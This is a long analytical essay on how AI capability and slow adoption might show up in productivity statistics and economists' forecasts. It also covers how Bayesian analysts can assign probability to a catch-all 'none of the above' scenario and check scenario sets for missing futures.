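| Extreme m, 2026 use, modest gain | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Extreme m, 2026 use, substantial gain | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Extreme m, 2026 use, extreme gain | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% | 2.4% |

In the last three rows, AI can help with half of all the work in the economy but performs only 5 percent of task instances, close to the modest scenario's 4 percent. If the gain per instance also stays at that scenario's level, the rise in TFP looks modest too. An analyst who had to choose among the published scenarios would choose the modest one and might well conclude that AI was a minor technology.

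The resemblance weakens if the gain per instance also grows. With the extreme gain, TFP rises by 2.4 percent, nearer to the substantial scenario than the modest one. The effect on GDP also depends on how much of the work AI takes over completely. GDP would be about 2 percent higher than without AI under the modest scenario's other settings, and roughly 5 percent higher under the extreme scenario's. Slow uptake therefore makes highly capable AI hard to detect in TFP and GDP, but less so if the few firms that use it gain enormously.

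The model can therefore represent slow use, and the paper's online tool lets anyone choose the values. But none of the three published scenarios represents slow use. The lowest value of d in any of them is twice the mid-2026 level, and it appears only with the lowest m. The British government's 2026 set has the same gap.

Other values can make the three futures look identical. In the next table, also a new calculation, TFP rises by 0.7 percent in each.

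| Future | m | d | a | Task instances AI performs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability nearly stalls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Slow use | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Use without output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 24% |

Productivity statistics can't distinguish between these three futures. A survey of how much work people do with AI can identify use without output, but it can't distinguish slow use from a near-stall in capability. If nothing held firms back and d rose to 0.6 in all three, AI would perform 12 percent of task instances in the world where capability had nearly stalled, but 24 percent in the world of slow use. A government that had mistaken slow use for a stall would face twice the change it had planned for.

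Measuring m separately would solve the problem, but the estimate for 2026 already depends on use. Korinek and colleagues base it on the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Tasks with little use count as zero, even if AI could do them perfectly. The values for 2030, by contrast, come from ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Anyone who updated the 2026 measure each year and treated it as a measure of capability would mistake slow adoption for a stall in capability.

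Korinek and colleagues say that AI's small effects on the labour market so far fit two interpretations. Either AI's effects will remain modest, or the economy is at the very beginning of a more extreme scenario. A third possibility is slow adoption, which would keep the effects small for years while the potential for large ones grows.

The public seems to distinguish AI's capability from its use. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and converted the answers into the model's terms. The median answer for m was 0.44, close to the extreme scenario, but the median for d was 0.40, the same as in the substantial scenario.

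### Economists who expect capable AI and ordinary growth

Economists separate the two even more sharply. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so it too had no option below "slow".

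On average, the economists gave slow progress by 2030 a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent. The economists then forecast the economy in each scenario.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
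| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Overall growth of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which cluster around 2 percent, but it is almost the same as the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, yet the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only a quarter of their working hours. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person, so high prices and frequent errors can't explain the low figure.

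Timing partly explains the moderate growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029, because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 and most of that growth would come before the best systems. The forecasts for 2050 avoid this problem but are still moderate. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year and AI assistance in 62 percent of working hours. To explain why growth would be so ordinary, they most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers.

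Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI itself or about its effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about AI itself. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. This variance measures how widely growth would range if you picked an economist at random and then picked an outcome from that economist's forecast.

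| Source of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which level of AI progress occurs | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress. But all disagreement between economists accounts for only about a sixth of the total variance. Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

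The method is biased towards this result because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so they counted disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economic effects. The bias is probably small. The economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that the bias accounts for one or two of the 16 percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same description.

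A scenario set that varies only capability therefore leaves out most of what economists disagree about. The economists may still be wrong to expect ordinary growth. The survey's website prominently displayed historical figures, which Karger and colleagues say may have pulled the forecasts towards past values.

### How slow use can slow capability

Capable AI might not coexist with an ordinary economy for long, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and the money for it comes from customers and from investors who expect customers later. Korinek and colleagues leave out this link by setting m and d separately, so firms in their model could ignore AI for years without affecting how fast it improves.

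Suppose a developer earns $20 billion, raises another $20 billion from investors and spends the whole $40 billion on computing. The next year it wants to spend $80 billion. If its revenue doubles, investors have to provide $40 billion, still one dollar for each dollar of revenue. If revenue grows only to $25 billion, they have to provide $55 billion, more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. They may do this for a year or two in the hope of later profits, but they are likely to refuse eventually. Growth in computing power then slows, and AI probably improves more slowly.

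Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $448 billion in capital investments in 2025. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 1.6 percent to American GDP in 2030, or roughly $500 billion. That is about what the five companies invested in 2025, and AI companies would receive only part of it. The comparison is loose because the five also invest in things other than AI and sell worldwide. Still, investment seems unlikely to grow quickly for many years if AI's economic effects remain that small.

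Slow adoption can also deprive developers of data from real-world use. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars improved this way. Better cars could drive in more places, which produced better data for the next version. The process took two decades because nobody could safely put many unreliable cars on the road.

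AI companies can get around both limits. They don't need hospitals and insurers to buy AI if programmers buy enough of it, and they can use their own systems to speed up research. Slow adoption across the economy would then do little to slow capability gains.

Where the limits do apply, slow use eventually leads to what looks like a capability stall. An analyst could tell from the order of events whether weak demand or a technical limit caused it. If revenue disappoints and spending on computing falls before AI stops improving, weak demand is the likely cause, and progress could resume when demand recovers. If AI stops improving while developers are still buying more computing power every year, the cause is more likely to be technical.

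Revenue is evidence about both capability and uptake. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it as one of three ways to forecast when AI will take over programming at AI companies. An analyst who treats rising revenue as both a capability indicator and a separate economic indicator counts the same evidence twice.

### Capability and the economy in late 2026

By late 2026 a capability-stall scenario had become very hard to defend. One benchmark for progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and by August the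 group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

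The economic figures look quite different.

| Measure (United States) | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18% | Late 2025 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Late 2025 |
| Firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks | 23% | Late 2025 |
| GDP growth | 2.4% a year | Five years to 2025 |
| TFP growth | 1.0% a year | Five years to 2025 |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | February 2026 |

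Korinek and colleagues take their figures on firms' AI use from the Census Bureau and warn that these overstate how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI to a few tasks now and then. In September 2026, they described the effects on the labour market as relatively muted, even though AI use had grown rapidly.

Studies of particular groups of workers disagree. Karger and colleagues summarise one in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Another American study found that employment in exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. AI may be affecting some beginners, but these findings don't yet show a change in the whole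 economy.

Rapid AI progress and a calm economy are consistent with slow uptake, but also with the first year of a transformation. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027. The dates of the figures also exaggerate the contrast between capability and economic effect. The evidence on capability is from November 2026, while the survey of firms is about a year older, and much of the AI that impressed forecasters in November did not exist when firms answered. Capability figures will usually be newer than economic ones, because a laboratory can test a model in days while a statistical office needs months to produce its figures. An analyst who compares the latest of each will therefore tend to overestimate how slow uptake is.

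### Whether capable AI will shorten the delay

AI may raise productivity much faster than electrification, which took forty years to do so. Computers took less time than earlier technologies. An article from the IMF (2025) calls the productivity gains from information technology unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effect of steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technology.

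The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI itself removes much of the delay in adoption. The paper is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had examined about 50 uses of prediction software in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones were harder to check for safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

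The forecasters reply that these examples come from cautious institutions and the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the forecasters cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. A person can consult AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without new equipment or anyone's permission.

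These figures show that people start using AI quickly. They are weaker evidence that AI quickly changes what organisations produce, because a doctor who uses AI to check one treatment plan a week counts as a user. The forecasters answer that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could take a tariff policy from a single conversation with AI. The point about influence is fair, but GDP would rise only if such conversations led to more or better goods and services.

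The forecasters also think that the only users who matter much are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use AI and face little regulation, so they could automate their own research while hospitals and insurers were still deciding whether to adopt AI. The resulting superintelligence could then help overcome the remaining barriers to adoption, for example by persuading bureaucracies to simplify their procedures.

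Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the barriers are outside the AI, so better AI can't remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it. The main dispute is whether a much more capable AI could get such a system replaced, or would have to wait for committee approval as people do. Historical evidence can't settle this, because earlier technologies couldn't argue for their own adoption.

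Both sides could be right for a time. AI companies might automate their own research while the rest of the economy changes slowly, an extreme case of slow uptake. Capability indicators would then rise faster than ever while most economic indicators barely moved.

Members of the two camps tried to find predictions for the next few years on which they firmly disagreed. They spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 and, to their surprise, failed. They set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published later that year:

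- AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029.
- Until AI can do virtually everything that people can, its use will spread fairly gradually.
- In early 2029 the world will probably still look basically as it did in 2025.

If both views predict the same benchmark scores and economy until 2029, neither benchmarks nor economic data can show before then which view is correct. Both camps drew this conclusion and called for new metrics that would distinguish their predicted futures sooner.

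Their forecasts have since moved apart. In 2025 the three forecasters from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed in the joint statement that their view would be wrong if developers built and deployed such a system within a decade. The next two years may therefore provide much better evidence than either side expected in 2025, if someone measures how much AI is used as well as what it can do.

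### Indicators that would separate the three futures

Total output is a poor indicator here, since all three futures predict that it will barely change. The following would be more useful.

| Indicator | Capability stall | Slow use | Use without output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's reliability on complete, real jobs | Levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
| Time from a new capability to its common use | Short | Long | Short |
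| Share of working hours in which people use AI | Levels off | Low | High |
| Productivity lead of firms that use AI heavily | Small | Large, but few such firms | Small or none |

The most direct test of slow use is how long firms take to use AI for a task after AI becomes able to do it. For each task, analysts could measure the time from when AI first does it as cheaply and reliably as a typical worker to when firms use AI for a quarter of that work. Starting from a benchmark score would be too early, because a model can pass a test long before anyone can buy a product that does the job. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become good enough to have large effects in particular fields. That system could supply the start dates.

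The average delay between AI mastering a task and firms commonly using it can be misleading. Suppose AI masters ten office tasks in January 2027, and by the end of the year firms commonly use it for three of them, each after about six months. The average delay is six months, which seems fast, but it leaves out the seven tasks for which firms still don't use AI. A better measure is the share of tasks that reach common use within a year of AI mastering them, which here is 30 percent. Analysts can then compare tasks mastered in 2027 with those mastered in 2028 to see whether the delay is getting shorter, as the AI Futures Project predicts.

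Productivity at firms that use AI heavily helps show whether output is low because few firms use AI or because using it doesn't raise output. If heavy users become much more productive than similar firms, the technology works and output should rise as other firms adopt it. If they don't, wider use alone won't raise output much. Well-managed firms may adopt AI sooner and would have done better anyway, so the comparison should track the same firms from before they adopted it. It should also include their spending on training and reorganisation. Heavy users that have no lead but are spending a lot on these changes may be at the bottom of a J-curve. If they aren't spending on them, they have probably just added AI to their old way of working, like the factory owners who attached an electric motor to the shafts they had used with steam engines.

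## How to give a catch-all hypothesis a probability

Analysts can look for signs of slow AI adoption because somebody has described that scenario. For futures that nobody has described, they have only the catch-all hypothesis. They can guess a prior for it, but its likelihood is harder to estimate because "none of the above" doesn't specify what evidence to expect.

Astronomers faced this difficulty with the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, and in the nineteenth century Urbain Le Verrier found that it shifted faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The discrepancy is about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier had already explained the odd motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune, so he proposed another one inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein's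 general theory of relativity accounted for the whole discrepancy.

Suppose an astronomer in 1880 had listed Newton's theory with an inner planet, Newton's theory with some other unseen matter, and a catch-all for everything else. General relativity was in the catch-all, and it makes the discrepancy all but certain. But the catch-all also contained countless theories that would make the discrepancy zero, or ten times as large. Its likelihood is an average over all of them:

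P(E | catch-all) = w₁ × P(E | H₁) + w₂ × P(E | H₂) + …

Here E is the evidence, H₁ and H₂ are unlisted theories, and each weight w is the probability of the corresponding theory if the catch-all is true. The astronomer knew neither the theories nor the weights. Salmon concluded that evaluating this likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science.

Someone who knows how a listed theory is likely to fail may sometimes be able to say roughly what evidence to expect, even without knowing what will replace the theory. Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, argues that physicists could have anticipated the size of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit without general relativity, if they had thought of Newton's law as an approximation that needs small corrections. They didn't think of it that way, so this is partly hindsight.

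### Keeping some probability in reserve

Shimony wanted every investigation to include a catch-all to keep the list of hypotheses open, but, as Wenmackers and Romeijn note, he suggested giving it no numerical prior. The philosopher John Earman later described a version in which the catch-all does have a probability, and each new theory takes its prior from that probability. Earman called this "shaving off" and saw it as a problem that later theories get smaller and smaller priors.

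Suppose the ministry reserves 10 percent for the catch-all and gives each new scenario half of what is left. The first gets 5 percent and the fifth gets 0.3 percent. The ministry's original five results then raise scenario C (capable AI in a flat economy) to about 59 percent against A and B if it is the first scenario added, but to about 8 percent if it is the fifth. The order in which officials think of scenarios shouldn't matter that much.

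It isn't clear that the reserve should shrink. Ruhmkorff points out in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that finding a better theory may be a reason to raise the probability of the catch-all, because it shows that the old list was incomplete. A ministry that has just added C has learned something about the future, but also that its analysts can miss an important scenario.

### Comparing only the listed theories

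Salmon's own solution was to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only how it compares with its rivals. For the ministry's scenarios,

P(B | E) / P(A | E) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | A)]

The catch-all doesn't appear in this equation. With equal priors and the five results, B is four times as probable as A, whatever the probability of the catch-all. Salmon thought this was enough for science, where the practical question is usually which available theory to prefer.

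It is not enough for the ministry, which has to decide how much to stake on B. In the 1962 discussion, Barnard made the same point about likelihoods, which give the odds on one hypothesis against another but not "as against the rest of the universe". Lindley said he would happily bet at two to one on a hypothesis with a conditional probability of a third. Barnard replied that this made sense only if Lindley knew the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which would be void if the condition turned out false. But if the ministry cuts its cyber defence budget because AI seems to be stalling, it can't void that decision when AI turns out not to have stalled.

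Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, goes further, arguing that doing well against listed rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. A new idea can also change what people think they have observed. Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find what they take to be pictures of ducks all over the temples of a lost civilisation. Rabbits are unknown, having died out in antiquity. When someone digs up the remains of a rabbit, it becomes plausible that the pictures showed rabbits.

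The ministry's records could change in the same way. An analyst who has never thought of C may see that hospitals don't use AI to read scans and record that AI can't read them. Once C is on the list, the analyst may instead conclude that AI can already read scans and hospitals are slow to use it. Correcting the record would then change the odds between A and B as well.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

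Wenmackers and Romeijn developed these ideas into open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability assignments, each of which gives a probability to every possible run of evidence. The catch-all is the set of all assignments that no listed theory produces. Its prior is an unspecified number between zero and one, and its likelihood is also unspecified.

Carrying two unknowns through every calculation is cumbersome, so they recommend that analysts leave the catch-all out unless it is needed, and treat their probabilities as conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, analysts split it off from the catch-all, give it a prior as if it had been there from the start, and work out how well it predicts the evidence they already have. A second rule, used alongside Bayes' rule, then multiplies the probability of each old hypothesis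 by 1 − p, where p is the new hypothesis's final probability.

If a ministry official proposes C after the five results, the probabilities are 74 percent for C, 21 percent for B and 5 percent for A, the same as if C had been on the list from the beginning.

This is a good way to repair a list, but it does little for a ministry that hasn't yet thought of C. Until it does, B's 80 percent still depends on the assumption that A or B is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and say their approach concerns only conditional belief. They don't settle when to look for a new hypothesis, but they suggest that evidence that is very unlikely under every listed hypothesis is a good reason to start.

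#### Objections from awareness growth

Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for thinking of a possibility one had not considered before. They disagree about whether people should then keep the ratios between the probabilities they gave to the old possibilities. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* lists several philosophers on each side. Romanovskiy's *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (2022) gives counterexamples to the rule of keeping these ratios but still uses it as part of a general procedure for revising probabilities.

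The rule can go wrong in the ministry's case. Suppose its analysts gave the boom a prior of 50 percent because they assumed that capable AI would transform the economy. When they realise that firms might not use it, they have a reason to doubt the boom but no new reason to doubt the stall. C's prior should then come entirely from the boom, making the priors 40 percent for the boom, 50 for the stall and 10 for C, instead of 45, 45 and 10. After the five results, C's probability is 73 percent instead of 74. The difference is small because the evidence for C is strong, and the choice of rule would matter more if the evidence were weaker.

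De Canson rejects the more basic objection that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a proposition with unknown content. Suppose you receive a wrapped book and have only ever heard of novels and poetry collections. If the friend who gave it to you loves experimental literature, you can be fairly confident that it is neither, even though you can't say what it is. Listed hypotheses can be just as obscure. Someone with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

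Romanovskiy replies, in effect, that the catch-all, unlike the physics, is something nobody understands. He compares it to a container of names, where we don't know the container's size, how many names it holds, what they are or what they stand for. He therefore argues against giving the catch-all a definite prior, and thinks the case against giving it a definite likelihood is even stronger.

De Canson is right about the prior. An official who knows that half of the ministry's past lists missed the actual outcome has a good reason to give the catch-all a large prior. But the official can't tell from those misses whether the missing future would bring record test scores or a jump in wages. To estimate the likelihood, the official needs to know something about what kind of future is missing, as you did about your friend's taste in books.

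#### Convergence on the truth

De Heide shows that none of the versions of the open-minded approach proposed by Wenmackers and Romeijn guarantees that an analyst will eventually find the true hypothesis, even once it is on the list. The danger is that people may keep adding new hypotheses fitted to past evidence, without end.

Suppose the list includes the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and the coin really is fair. After ten tosses, somebody proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen and that the next toss will be heads. The ten tosses were 1,024 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the fair-coin hypothesis, so even a prior of 1 percent gives it a posterior of 91 percent. If the next toss is tails, that refutes the new hypothesis, but somebody can propose another that fits all eleven tosses. The analyst may keep making confident but worthless predictions indefinitely,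 even though the correct hypothesis was on the list from the start.

De Heide's remedy is to limit the priors of new hypotheses and give them no credit for old evidence. The analyst sets a new hypothesis's likelihood for evidence that came in before anyone proposed it equal to the probability the analyst had already given that evidence. C would then join the ministry's list with 10 percent instead of 74 percent, and B would keep 72 percent. If the next five results looked like the first five, C would rise to 68 percent.

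That delays the ministry, and the right amount of caution depends on where C came from. If an official invented C to fit the five results, it makes sense to wait for new ones. If the official found C in a report written before the results came in, ignoring those results would discard good evidence. Analysts can calculate C's probability with and without the five results. If the two figures are far apart, the case for C rests mainly on results from before anyone proposed it.

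### Possible likelihoods for the ministry's catch-all

Now suppose that nobody at the ministry thinks of C, but its analysts give the catch-all a prior of 10 percent and A and B 45 percent each. The following table shows how these probabilities change after the five results, and after the longer run in which four capability indicators appear and ten economic ones do not. Each row uses a different assumption about the catch-all's likelihood.

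| Assumption about the catch-all | Catch-all after 5 results | B after 5 results | Catch-all after 14 results | B after 14 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These results are impossible | 0% | 80% | 0% | 99.98% |
| All possible outcomes are equally likely | 21% | 63% | 7% | 93% |
| All indicators appear at one unknown rate | 13% | 70% | 8% | 92% |
| Capability and economic indicators each have their own unknown rate | 42% | 46% | 96% | 4% |
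| These results are certain | 90% | 8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the analysts admit that they have no idea how likely the five results are under the catch-all, that likelihood can be anything from 0 to 1, and B's probability after the results can be anything from 8 to 80 percent. This range is honest but not much help to a minister. A modest assumption narrows it. If no future makes any of the five results more than 80 percent likely, and the indicators are independent, the catch-all's likelihood can't exceed 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and B's probability is at least 21 percent.

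Another approach is to treat every outcome as equally likely under the catch-all, as if each indicator were a coin toss. Five indicators have 32 possible outcomes, so each outcome has a probability of 1/32, or about 0.031. The observed outcome had a probability of 0.020 under B and 0.005 under A, so the catch-all's probability rises from 10 to 21 percent. The analysts would at least notice that something was wrong with their list of scenarios.

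With fourteen indicators, the catch-all's probability falls to 7 percent, even though the scenario list is no better than before. B is wrong about capability but right about the economy. B makes the absence of an economic indicator 1.6 times as likely as a coin toss does, while a coin toss makes the appearance of a capability indicator 2.5 times as likely as B does. With more than about two economic indicators for every capability indicator, B therefore predicts better overall than coin tosses. Another fourteen results like these would lower the catch-all's probability to below 3 percent.

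If the fourteen indicators had been seven of each kind, A and B would both have predicted badly and the catch-all would have risen to 72 percent. The probability of a vague catch-all therefore rises enough to alert analysts only when every listed scenario predicts very badly. It won't help them notice a scenario that is wrong about something important but right about most of what they measure.

A catch-all can do better if its predictions change with the evidence. Suppose that every indicator of a given kind has the same chance of appearing, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that all n indicators of that kind appear is then 1/(n + 1), and so is the probability that none appear. For four capability and ten economic indicators, this gives 1/5 × 1/11, or 1/55, about 100 times the likelihood under B. The catch-all's probability rises to 96 percent,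 even though no one has described C.

But this works only because the analysts gave the two kinds of indicator separate rates. With a single rate for all fourteen, the catch-all falls to 8 percent. Analysts who separate capability from the economy have already allowed for the two to diverge, so they were already close to thinking of C. The result also depends on the indicators being independent once the rates are known. If the ten economic series amount to one observation, the catch-all reaches only 21 percent.

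### How large the prior should be

Salmon thought of priors as rough estimates of how often similar kinds of hypotheses have succeeded. For a catch-all, the natural equivalent is how often past scenario sets left out what actually happened. Analysts could estimate this by comparing old scenario sets about climate emissions, energy or geopolitics with later events.

The result would depend heavily on what counts as a miss. Every set misses if a scenario has to come true in full, and none does if a scenario only has to be the best match. A more useful rule is to count a miss when the indicators show a pattern that no one would have expected under any scenario in the set.

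The chance that a scenario set omits the actual outcome also depends on its subject. Emissions scenarios often differ in the amount emitted, so a set that runs from very low to very high will probably contain the actual total. It may still omit the reason for that total, for example if emissions fall because of a recession and every low scenario assumed cleaner energy. Geopolitical scenarios are more likely to depend on particular events, such as a war or the collapse of a government, which are easier to omit. A record of how often emissions scenarios contained the actual total would therefore be a poor guide to AI scenarios, where the combination of developments matters as much as the size of any one of them.

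Even a good record leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose analysts find 20 comparable scenario sets, and six of them left out what actually happened. Their best estimate of the catch-all's probability is about 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 12 to 54 percent. If several of the sets came from the same few authors, the true uncertainty is greater.

The way a team built its scenario set can also suggest a probability for the catch-all. The Government Office for Science judged 13 combinations plausible in 2023 but dropped eight of them. If all 13 had been equally probable, the eight would have had a combined probability of 62 percent. That is probably too high a prior, since some of the eight may have differed from a published scenario in ways that hardly matter. But it suggests that Savage was optimistic in thinking "something else" is usually very improbable. Savage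 himself said the catch-all was workable only for someone who could believe in good faith that it was improbable.

#### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue for giving the catch-all a high prior. Scientists have often accepted a theory because they had eliminated every rival they could think of. Later scientists proposed alternatives that the earlier evidence had supported equally well, and came to prefer them. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably also have plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of.

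If at least one unknown theory is probably as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should be about as probable as the best known one. Ruhmkorff shows in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that the best known theory's probability then can't rise above about one half, however many known rivals scientists eliminate. After the ministry's five results, B and the catch-all would each have a probability of 44 percent, and A would have 11 percent.

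Ruhmkorff isn't convinced by Stanford's argument, because the history shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, but not that alternatives exist in any particular case today. He also points out that it is hard to tell which fields the argument applies to, because the failure Stanford describes is misjudging when all the possibilities have been covered. He tentatively concludes that scientists may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories. Rowbottom thinks the challenge doesn't depend on predicting from history, since anyone confident in a theory needs some reason to think that no serious alternative is missing.

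The objection that alternatives may not exist has less force against scenario sets. It is easy to see which futures a set with only a boom and a stall leaves out, whereas nobody in 1880 could have identified general relativity as a missing theory. How probable the missing futures are remains uncertain. Stanford's argument supports a substantial prior for the catch-all, but it can't determine whether that prior should be 20 percent or 50.

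#### When finding no alternative is evidence

A failed search for alternatives can be a reason to lower the catch-all's prior. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) considers scientists who have searched long and thoroughly for an alternative to a theory without finding one. Its example is particle physicists who believed from the 1980s that only the Higgs mechanism could explain the available data, although they didn't know which version was right. In 2012 experimenters found the particle the mechanism predicted.

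The argument depends on how many alternatives exist. If there are many, somebody is more likely to have found one, and the scientists' own theory is less likely to be correct. Finding none is therefore evidence that there are few, which supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues prove that this holds under fairly weak assumptions, provided the scientists aren't already certain there are infinitely many alternatives. They count two theories as different only if they make different predictions, and they ignore small differences such as the exact value of a parameter. The ministry could similarly treat two futures as the same if their differences don't affect its indicators or decisions.

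The weakness is that scientists may also find nothing because the problem is too hard or because they didn't search well. Suppose an official thinks the ministry's list is equally likely to be complete or to lack an important scenario. A good search would find the missing scenario 80 percent of the time and a poor search would find it 10 percent of the time, and the official thinks the ministry's search was equally likely to have been good or poor. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises from 50 to 65 percent, but the probability that the search was poor also rises, from 50 to 61 percent. The list would have an 83 percent chance of being complete if the official knew the search was good, but only a 53 percent chance if the official knew it was poor.

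Dawid and colleagues suggest using the record of similar theories in the same field to judge how many alternatives there are. For scenarios, that record is how past scenario sets performed. Their approach also means that the ministry can't treat having found no alternatives as evidence that its set is complete if it never looked for them. Its analysts' first impression of how much probability to reserve is also unreliable, because people tend to set aside too little for what a list leaves out.

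A high prior still can't make up for a poor likelihood. If the ministry gives the catch-all a prior of 50 percent and treats all outcomes as equally likely under it, the fourteen results lower its probability to 42 percent. If somebody describes C and gives it a prior of only 1 percent, the same results raise its probability to 84 percent.

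## How to check a scenario set for missing alternatives before it is used

Describing a missing future and giving it a small prior helped the ministry more than reserving a large probability for unknown futures. Missing futures are therefore worth searching for before anyone starts to follow indicators. Search methods range from an hour's work on paper to months of expert interviews.

### Splitting the future with yes-or-no questions

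The simplest check is to ask a yes-or-no question about the future, then split each answer with another such question. Each possible future falls under either yes or no, so the list is exhaustive at every stage, even if the analysts have failed to imagine some of the futures it covers.

GO-Science groups its 2026 scenarios into three trajectories that look like a list of this kind but, as worded, overlap and leave a gap. If AI progress has slowed by 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress has continued, AI matches most people at most of these tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. If it has taken off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. AI that matches most people at 80 percent of tasks and outperforms them at 30 percent fits both "slowed" and "continued", while AI that outperforms experts at 80 percent of tasks doesn't fit well in any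 of the three.

The list can be repaired by asking two questions in order. The first is whether AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, the second is whether it matches most people at most of those tasks. Every outcome then fits exactly one of three entries, even an outcome in which governments have banned the best models and AI has become less capable. Adding the question of whether people use AI in at least a quarter of their working hours splits the three entries into six. Two of the six combine highly capable AI with low use, a combination that GO-Science left out.

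As in any coarse list, some entries are too broad to predict much. Under "slowed, with low use", spending on computing might rise if AI has hit a technical plateau, or collapse if a war has cut off the supply of chips. An analyst can keep splitting an entry until they can give a rough probability for each indicator under it. But splitting can't go on for long, since ten independent yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 entries. The list also misses any distinction that the questions don't cover. For example, none of the six entries separates AI use that raises output from AI use that doesn't.

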